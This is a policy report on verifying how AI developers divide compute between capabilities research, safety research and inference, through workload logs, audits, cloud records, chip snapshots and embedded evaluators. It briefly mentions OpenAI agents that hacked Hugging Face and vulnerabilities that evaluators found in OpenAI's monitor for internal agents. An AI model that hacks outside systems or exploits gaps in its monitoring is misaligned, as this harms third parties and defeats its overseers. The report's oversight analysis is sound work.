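| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | All R&D, including safety | Below |
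| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Could be either |

If the OpenAI estimates are right, Gan's rule would have identified research as the source in 2024. In 2025 it would have identified customers, assuming they could use the released chips. The model holds the full-speed shares constant, so it doesn't show how a regulator should respond to a developer whose split changes that quickly.

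Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities research, while acknowledging that the true research share could be below the 64% line. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If safety takes 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute, capabilities research exceeds 64% of all compute only if R&D exceeds 68%. If exactly 73% of compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, free users and staff outside R&D would have to account for less than 5% of all compute. If they took 15%, as in the earlier example, R&D would have 58% and capabilities research about 55%. The advice would then reverse, provided that customers could use the chips eventually freed from research.

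The choice of unit could also move a developer across the line, since Gan's model divides computing capacity but the estimates divide spending.

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably tell a regulator which side of the line they are on, but outsiders cannot currently confirm it. Lifland's proposed reports would help, because their categories closely match the three shares in Gan's model. The reports would need to count compute for free users as external inference and compute for research agents as R&D. Checking the answer would then require access to the developer's records.

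A regulator would also need to know how far safety research advances capabilities. Gan tests constant rules that a regulator chooses before learning how safety research works. If safety research has no effect on capabilities, the chosen rule leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best rule tested. If it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points in the main case. Capabilities then arrive sooner than the regulator planned for and customers lose less service, so a better-informed regulator would require more safety research.

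## A proposed system of workload logs, audits and public reports

A regulator can apply rules like Gan's only if it knows how each developer splits its compute. On November 17, 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to measure and verify this split. A developer would log every job on its chips, convert the chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. It would then publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

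No developer appears to have adopted the system yet. Dean and Larsen published it quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

### What the log records

The log covers all the compute a company uses, including small experiments. Lifland says tracking only the large training runs would not be enough. If a government delayed those runs but left experiments alone, researchers would keep finding better methods that no model yet used. AI could then advance suddenly when training resumed, and China might steal the methods in the meantime.

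Every entry gives the chip type, the GPU-hours and the time the job ran. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | User | Model and data | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
| External inference | Customer's key or login | Model and tokens | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Employee's or agent's key | Model and tokens | Whether it feeds into training, and any R&D jobs it launched |
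| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model and tokens | The jobs it watches |

Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a short made-up log. One researcher's training script uses 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. A customer runs 41 million tokens through a model on Google's TPUs, and a misuse classifier on H100s also processes 41 million tokens, presumably the same ones. Someone inside the company is using a model called m6-preview, apparently one that customers don't have yet.

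With the links, an auditor could trace which experiments an agent started and report the agent's compute with and without them. Anthropic's 12% figure for AI-driven research would have been much easier to interpret if the company had published it both ways.

### A worked example

To convert a log into percentages, the developer multiplies each job's GPU-hours by a weight for the type of chip, such as the number of H100s that would match one chip's performance. It also has to estimate idle compute, which includes spare machines, machines that are down and new racks not yet in service.

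Suppose a small developer logs four jobs in two weeks. The table below uses Epoch AI's weight of 2.53 for a GB200 and assumes a weight of 0.65 for Trainium2, an Amazon chip.

| Job | Chip | GPU-hours | Weight | H100-equivalent hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | GB200 | 60,000 | 2.53 | 151,800 | 59.1% |
| Answering customers | Trainium2 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 65,000 | 25.3% |
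| Checking for misuse | H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 7.8% |
| Studying deception in a finished model | H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.9% |
| Idle | H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.9% |

The training run takes 30% of the unweighted GPU-hours but 59% of the weighted ones. The weights are debatable. If the developer counted a GB200 as two H100s, training's share would fall to 53%, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios with their results.

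The next step is to sort the compute into categories. Dean and Larsen count the compute behind customers' requests as capabilities compute if the developer later trains on those requests. If it trains on a tenth of them, 6,500 hours move into that category and the capabilities share rises to 61.6%. If reviewers decide that the deception study also helps to make models more capable, the share rises to 65.5%.

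### Which research counts as capabilities research

In the proposal, a job is capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects," even if it also makes models safer. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. The remaining R&D has a "minimal" effect on capabilities. AI classifiers and human reviewers would share the sorting.

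These two definitions overlap because a job that helps capabilities slightly has an effect that is both positive and minimal. Several common kinds of safety research have this effect.

Interpretability research is one example of work that is hard to classify. Suppose researchers spend a month studying how a finished model represents false statements. When they log the job, it has no effect on capabilities and belongs with the other R&D. A year later, engineers may use the findings to clean up training data, which may improve the next model. The reviewers have to classify the job before anyone knows this, so a strict reading of "any" would require them to predict the uses of basic research.

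Training a monitor is easier to classify as safety work if the monitor only screens customers' requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, because blocking those requests doesn't make the underlying model more capable. A monitor that watches research agents is harder to classify, because a company that trusts its monitor can let the agents work with less human supervision, which speeds up research. The classification could affect a lot of compute, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly a fifth to a job's inference.

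The same evaluation can count as either safety or capabilities research. A company might run a hacking test to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, or run it on twenty versions of the model to find the one that programs best. The code and the GPU-hours per version would be identical. The most practical rule is probably to classify the job by the decision its result was for, and to count it as capabilities research if the company used the result to choose what to train next.

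Under the proposal, alignment training that improves the product seems to count as capabilities research. That would include most reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of the ChatGPT work that OpenAI could have called a "safety effort" in 2024 would therefore count as capabilities research.

Westover and Sheffield suggest that experts should mostly agree on how any such definition classifies a job, even when they disagree about how much the job helps capabilities. This is a useful test, and "any positive effect" does badly on it because reviewers would have to settle that disagreement before they could classify a job. A list of activities would be cruder but easier to apply. Dean and Larsen think the exact wording isn't very important as long as companies can't get large capability gains from compute outside the capabilities category. That is a reasonable standard for a limit on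 capabilities research.

These categories are less suitable for measuring safety research, because the second includes anything that does little for capabilities. An agent that drafts contracts for the legal department seems to belong there, since it is internal inference without a significant effect on capabilities. A developer could therefore raise its "non-capabilities" share by running more agents for legal work. To check a promise like OpenAI's 20%, an auditor would need a separate label for safety research, with its own definition.

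### When the labels are right

Even a perfectly labeled log can give the wrong impression of how fast a developer's models will improve, because safety research can advance capabilities too. Gan treats this as a separate problem from telling safety research and capabilities research apart, and better auditing doesn't solve it.

The size of the effect depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose a fifth of safety compute advances capabilities just as capabilities research does, as the AI Futures Project assumed for its minimum shares. A developer that reports 20% for capabilities and 11% for safety is then effectively using 22.2% for capabilities, which is close to the reported figure. In the group's own example, with 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety, the effective share is 10%, double the reported one.

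Dean and Larsen's strict rule avoids this by counting mixed research entirely as capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, however, an hour of alignment training that also improves the product would use up as much of the allowance as an hour spent purely on making models more capable. A company would then have a reason to drop the alignment training first, even if it was some of its most useful safety work.

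### The two sample disclosures

Dean and Larsen give two examples of what a developer might publish. In the first, the developer does nothing to slow its research. In the second, it has moved compute from capabilities research to other uses.

| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% | 1% |
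| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The totals of 66% and 20% include both capabilities R&D and the customer compute that feeds into training. The numbers are all invented, but they show where the authors expect the freed compute to go. Of the 46 percentage points that leave capabilities work, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to other R&D. Compute for the classifiers, which check customers' requests, grows roughly in proportion to compute for customers.

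Other R&D rises from about 6% of all R&D to 37%. If all of it were safety research, the second developer would meet Bengio and colleagues' target of one-third of R&D budgets, at least in compute. It would still be well short of the 25% of total compute in the AI Futures Project's August proposal.

Neither disclosure has a separate line for internal inference, although the log records it. Coding agents and reinforcement learning rollouts seem to fall under the two R&D lines. Readers therefore couldn't make the comparison between internal and external inference that Chan and colleagues recommend. The developer could easily add the figure, since it would already have the data.

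### What the public report contains

Besides the shares, each report would explain how the company made its estimate and how the auditor checked it. It would also give an estimated error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. This would be a large improvement on Anthropic's July figures, which came with no outside check.

Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company put outside the capabilities category. The sample is weighted by compute, so a project that used 20% of this compute is twenty times as likely to come up as one that used 1%. Suppose reviewers have wrongly classified projects that account for a share *p* of it. If each draw is independent, the chance that at least one of them appears among the 30 is

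1 − (1 − *p*)^30

This is 96% if *p* is 10% and 45% if *p* is 2%. A misclassification of 2% that lasted a year would almost certainly appear in at least one of the 26 reports. Readers would still have to recognize the problem from a short description, and whether they could would depend heavily on how much detail the company gives.

Under the proposal, companies would publish their reports through a channel that penalizes false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with heavier penalties. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic spent on compute every 15 minutes, on average, from July through September 2026, which helps explain why the state law is only the first step. Financial disclosures carry more liability, but companies publish them quarterly,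 and the proposal calls for a report every two weeks.

Some of the benefit would come before any penalty was imposed. A chief executive who has to sign off on a compute split every two weeks will want to be sure it's correct, and Dean and Larsen expect this to lead to a good deal of checking inside the company. That seems right. At present, nobody outside a company asks whether its staff classify research consistently, so its leaders may not know.

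### The audit and the 6% error

Lifland says the auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is split the way the company claims, and that the company isn't using more compute somewhere else. The second task requires evidence from outside the developer.

Dean and Larsen think plain logs would be unreliable if a developer were determined to mislead, especially under the pressure of a binding slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then. That figure comes from their analysis of what additional audit measures could achieve, and until a developer and an auditor have tried those measures, 6% is better treated as a target than as a known margin of error.

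How much a 6% error would matter depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a developer that reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities could really be using 21.2%. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of its compute, so research would be only 3% faster than the regulator thought, which would hardly matter.

If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, the audit would be good enough for a 20% cap but quite poor for a 5% cap. Under the 20% cap, the true share could be 26%, and research could run 14% faster than intended. Under the 5% cap, the true share could be 11%, and research could run 48% faster than intended.

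An error that large would also make the figures nearly useless for tracking safety research. It would exceed the 4% for other R&D in the first sample disclosure and be at least as large as the 3.5% to 6% of all compute that Anthropic's safety work probably took in its July week. A company might double or halve its safety research without the change exceeding the margin of error. To track safety compute, auditors would need to examine it much more closely than the company's total.

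### Cost

A company that already tracks its jobs to control costs should be able to set up the log without much difficulty, though it would have to add links between jobs and keep them accurate. Classifying the jobs will probably cost more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a smaller task of this kind, METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model usage to go through them with AI.

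That is under 0.03% of what Anthropic spent on compute in an average two weeks during the third quarter, and fifty reviews of the same size would cost about 1.3%. A full log would contain far more text than METR had, but reviewers wouldn't need to read it all. Because the shares depend on GPU-hours, reviewers could check the largest jobs individually and sample the rest.

Reliability may be a bigger problem than money. METR's investigators were unsure whether their AI tools had accurately described what the other AI agents did. A developer that uses its own model to classify its research jobs has similar reason for doubt, and an auditor who checks the labels with the same model may repeat its mistakes. Having people label a random sample blind would help here too.

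### Customer privacy

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. The proposed log therefore leaves out the text but records the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens and the chip time, which are enough to count the compute. If a monitor reads these customers' requests, its log also omits the text.

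For other customers, the log includes transcripts, which auditors might need to tell whether an outside account is an ordinary customer or is doing research whose results go back to the developer. But auditors could then read private conversations, which few of the people who had them would expect. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by starting with the token counts and opening transcripts only where something looked odd. The public would see only the report's totals for each category.

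The log also raises privacy concerns for employees, since it attaches a researcher's name to each R&D job. Chan and colleagues mention individual privacy as one reason to share some measurements only with auditors or a few government officials.

### Trade secrets

The public report is designed to reveal little about how a company builds its models. It states percentages, so a competitor can't work out the number of chips from it. The 30 project descriptions come only from research outside the capabilities category, and a company usually has the least reason to hide this research.

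The reports would still reveal some information. If they came out every two weeks, rivals could see the capabilities share jump when a company started a large training run, and could guess when its next model was coming. Quarterly averages would hide the timing better, but a company could then exceed a limit for weeks before anyone noticed.

Lifland would prefer public figures but considers the audit more important than publication. A developer could therefore show the split only to an auditor and a regulator, much as Chan and colleagues suggest for commercially sensitive data, and the regulator could use it to enforce a cap. But Dean and Larsen also hope that companies will slow down voluntarily once they can trust each other's reports, which requires competitors to see at least the capabilities share.

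### A cap on compute or a delay on new models

People disagree publicly about what to do with the figures. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather slow AI development by blocking companies' internal use of new models than by reallocating compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply by two supporters of compute caps writing under their forum names (elifland and romeo, 2026), compares a cap on capabilities compute with two versions of Hubinger's approach. Under a lag, a company can do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old. Under a freeze, it can't use any model above a fixed level of capability for that research.

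They rate caps as about equal to lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits, so they would prefer to combine a cap with one of the others. If one option proved much easier to get adopted, they would support that one.

Hubinger's preference for a lag is a weaker objection to the log than to the cap. A lag has the advantage that no one has to decide whether an interpretability experiment counts as capabilities research to calculate a share. But an auditor would still have to know which models the company's researchers and agents were using, and on which chips. A record like the m6-preview entry in the sample log could reveal a violation.

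## What cloud providers, chip monitoring and embedded evaluators can confirm

A developer writes its own workload log, so an auditor also needs evidence from other sources. Cloud providers keep their own records, chips could store traces of the models they run, and outside evaluators can work inside a developer and question its staff.

### Cloud providers' records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies know about the jobs their customers run. It is based on a review of large and small providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers.

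| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it |
| Job | Code, training data, settings | No |

Billing records alone set an upper limit on how much computing a customer did. If a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, it has 86.4 million GPU-hours, enough for 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the chips' theoretical 16-bit speed. At 35% utilization, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that records how busy the chips were can replace the assumed 35% with a measurement. Power readings give a rougher estimate, because a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does.

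Providers can probably tell large training runs from inference. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large pre-training run to use tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, keep them under a fairly constant load, pass data between machines in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet. Inference should look quite different, because requests arrive from outside at all hours, the load follows demand, and the chips exchange much less data.

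The best-known accuracy figure, cited by Heim and colleagues, is 95%, for classifiers tested on measurements from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. The classifiers had to identify which of ten model architectures a job used, so the figure doesn't measure how well a provider could separate training from inference. Such studies also used easier conditions than a provider would face, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs vary much more.

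Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider has to report customers to a regulator. It would matter much less for estimating how a developer splits its compute. Suppose training takes 60% and inference 40%, and a classifier mislabels 5% of each. It would estimate training's share at 59%, because the 3 percentage points of training it misses are mostly offset by the 2 points of inference it counts as training.

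No one seems to have published a follow-up test on a frontier developer's cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification research as nascent and gives rough estimates of each method's feasibility and development time. New tests would be useful because reinforcement learning takes up much more of training now than it did in 2024. A provider might recognize reinforcement learning rollouts because the chips generate a lot of text but send little of it to the internet. A classifier trained only on pre-training runs and customer traffic could easily misclassify them.

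Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they plan to use a large cluster for, and that the provider investigate if its classifier's results don't match the declaration. A developer's published compute split could serve as the declaration. The provider would then only have to judge whether its measurements fit the stated shares, which is easier than estimating them from scratch.

The provider's records don't show what a customer is using the chips for. A researcher who trains a model to lie, in order to study deception, may use the same number of chips for the same time as one who trains a model to write better code. To tell them apart, the provider would need at least the customer's code and data, which providers generally don't inspect without permission.

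Some newer processors include a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that could partly solve this problem. A customer could use it to prove that it ran a certain safety test, or didn't train on a certain dataset, without showing the provider anything else. Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. They would also prove only what the customer ran, so someone would still have to decide whether that work was safety research.

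Cloud records are strongest as evidence when the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google runs its own data centers, so the records of Google DeepMind's compute come from the same corporate group. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, but a regulator would then have less independent evidence. Anthropic rents from several suppliers, each of which sees only part of its compute. A regulator would have to combine their records to find the overall split.

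### Snapshots from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes collecting evidence on the chips so that governments can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, both at home and in other countries. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to establish how the equipment was used.

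The scheme works as follows:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of whatever part of a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, is in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector picks a random sample of chips and reads their logs.
4. For each saved snapshot, the developer identifies the run it came from. The two sides then check that training according to the transcript would have produced those weights.
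5. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that the inspector is sampling from a complete list.

To protect trade secrets, the developer gives the inspector hashes of the snapshots and transcripts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The inspector can therefore confirm that two files match without reading either one.

An inspector can check a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 2% of a developer's chips, and each of those chips saved at least one snapshot. An inspector who checks 150 of the developer's chips at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one chip from the run, whether the developer has 100,000 chips or a million.

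To show that no forbidden run took place, an inspector has to check, among other things, that the declared runs account for the chips' time. Suppose 20,000 H100s were busy for 60 days, and the developer declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilization, the run would take 50 days, leaving ten days unexplained. At 30%, it would take 58 or 59 days, leaving only one or two. The inspector would need to measure utilization, perhaps by repeating a short stretch of the run, before treating a ten-day gap as suspicious.

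Shavit lists several properties that an inspector could learn about a training run, including its total compute and the fraction of its steps that used reinforcement learning. Snapshots should also help distinguish rollouts from inference, which a cloud provider can confuse. The weights keep changing during reinforcement learning, whereas a chip that serves a finished model should hold the same weights in every snapshot. But snapshots can't separate external from internal inference, because a model has the same weights whether it answers a customer or writes code for the developer's own staff.

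The scheme also covers only large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Some of the rest went to big experiments that inspectors could check in the same way, but many experiments are small. Many older chips also lack the security features that would make their logs trustworthy. Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design with technical problems still to solve.

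*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification that cover both development and deployment. The methods include re-running part of a job to see whether it gives the declared result, and estimating the amount of computing from analog measurements of the chips. The measurements could reveal jobs that a developer left out of its declarations, which re-running declared jobs would miss.

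### How quickly monitoring has to work

A check that takes months may be good enough for an annual report on compute but too slow for an agreement to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such an agreement between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop advancing their models but keep installing chips. If the rival secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips.

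The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In the main example, monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement once the catch-up time falls to about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing.

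These costs are assumptions chosen for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The reasoning can still help set a target for how quickly inspectors should detect a secret run. Shavit's scheme is meant to detect violations from the past few months. If an inspection found a secret run three months after it began, more than two-fifths of a 6.9-month window would already have passed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

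Evaluators who work inside a developer can ask researchers why they ran a job, something no power reading or weight snapshot would reveal. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyze data.

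A passage from METR's report, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists what Anthropic showed the evaluators: measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. The evaluators also saw figures on staff numbers and AI use. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that the evaluators neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

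Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Test scores gave a central estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analyzing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

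METR was much more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. This finding shows what an embedded evaluator can contribute, because outsiders can only estimate Anthropic's training compute.

The finding doesn't completely rule out compute as a cause. A developer could keep its training runs on the same trend while running twice as many experiments, and the experiments could lead to better training methods. The extra R&D compute would then make its models improve faster. Tadepalli's objection to METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration rests on this possibility. Tadepalli also thinks that a large role for R&D compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict it. The data list that Mowshowitz quotes includes training compute in each domain but not the total compute used for experiments, which would help most to settle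 the disagreement.

The evaluators had also planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before the evaluators had reached any conclusion, and the summary gives no reason. The check might have been the first outside test of Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its R&D compute. The reason may have been innocent, such as a lack of time, but the episode shows that when access is voluntary, the developer can decide which of its claims outsiders examine.

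Evaluators can also test whether a company's own monitoring is complete. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. An auditor using such a system's records to count agents' compute would need to know about the vulnerabilities and the patches.

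### Confidentiality and what evaluators can publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

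Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy. It told the evaluators that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that its cofounder Sam McCandlish made the same argument publicly, while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If Anthropic has found ways to develop AI faster, publishing them would help its competitors do the same, so people who want AI development to slow down have a reason to keep those details private, apart from Anthropic's commercial interest. A company that couldn't redact anything would probably also show evaluators less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise.

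Evaluators can still publish conclusions that sometimes correct the company's account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI speeds up its research less than twofold. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two but called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

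An evaluator who sees a company's report both with and without redactions can also tell readers whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. Anthropic shared both versions of a risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR says experts could interpret much of the redacted material in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to read it. This makes METR's conclusion less convincing without the evidence, and the public has to trust its judgment on a question where its team was not unanimous. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions, and disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

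The objection is weaker for compute shares. Counting GPU-hours takes less interpretation than estimating how much AI has sped up research, and the result is a few percentages. An evaluator could report, for example, that R&D took 58% of Anthropic's compute in a quarter and that the company's own figure was within two points of that. Readers would know that someone had checked the company's figure, and competitors would learn nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. If even totals are too sensitive to publish, a regulator or legislature could see them in private. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly so that lawmakers can read the full METR report.

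Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations, which would be better than having one, because they could examine the same evidence separately and report whether they agreed.

### From easiest to hardest to confirm

Gan's paper on compute allocation also ranks the split between training and inference as easier to confirm than the split between safety and capabilities research. The table adds the other two claims a compute report is likely to include.

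| Claim, easiest first | Best outside evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Suppliers' bills, power records and chip shipments | Companies that supply their own compute |
| Training against inference | Measurements from clusters and chips | Rollouts and small experiments |
| Internal against external inference | Customer invoices and cloud companies' sales | Free users |
| Safety against capabilities research | An evaluator's review of sampled jobs | Research that does both |

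Total capacity is the easiest figure to confirm because several companies have separate records of it. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is twice the lower end, and suppliers' bills would remove most of that uncertainty. Google would be harder to check than Anthropic because it designs many of its own chips and runs its own data centers.

Disagreement over what counts as training or inference could easily matter more than measurement error. In the example above, a classifier that mislabeled 5% of the compute changed the training share by only one percentage point. Reclassifying rollouts changed it by 20 points in the earlier example of a developer that used reinforcement learning heavily. A regulator would need to decide how to count rollouts before worrying much about the classifier's accuracy.

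Internal and external inference can run on the same chips, with the same model, at the same time, so sales records help more than technical measurements in telling them apart. An auditor can match a sample of customer invoices to the tokens the developer says it produced for those customers. When customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company has sales records too. If nearly all of a developer's customers pay, these records could make its paid inference easier to confirm than its training share. Free users have no invoices, so the auditor would have to rely on the developer's account records to separate their usage from that of staff and agents.

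Safety research is the hardest share to confirm because someone has to judge each job, and the share is small enough for a few wrong judgments to distort it. If a team the size of METR's spent all eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's R&D jobs, at one hour per job, it could review about 1,100, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If safety's true share were 6%, the sampling error would be only about 1.4 percentage points either way. But if the reviewers misclassified 5% of the safety jobs and 5% of the others, they would report a safety share of about 10.4%. Reviewing more jobs would reduce the sampling error but not the error from misclassification.
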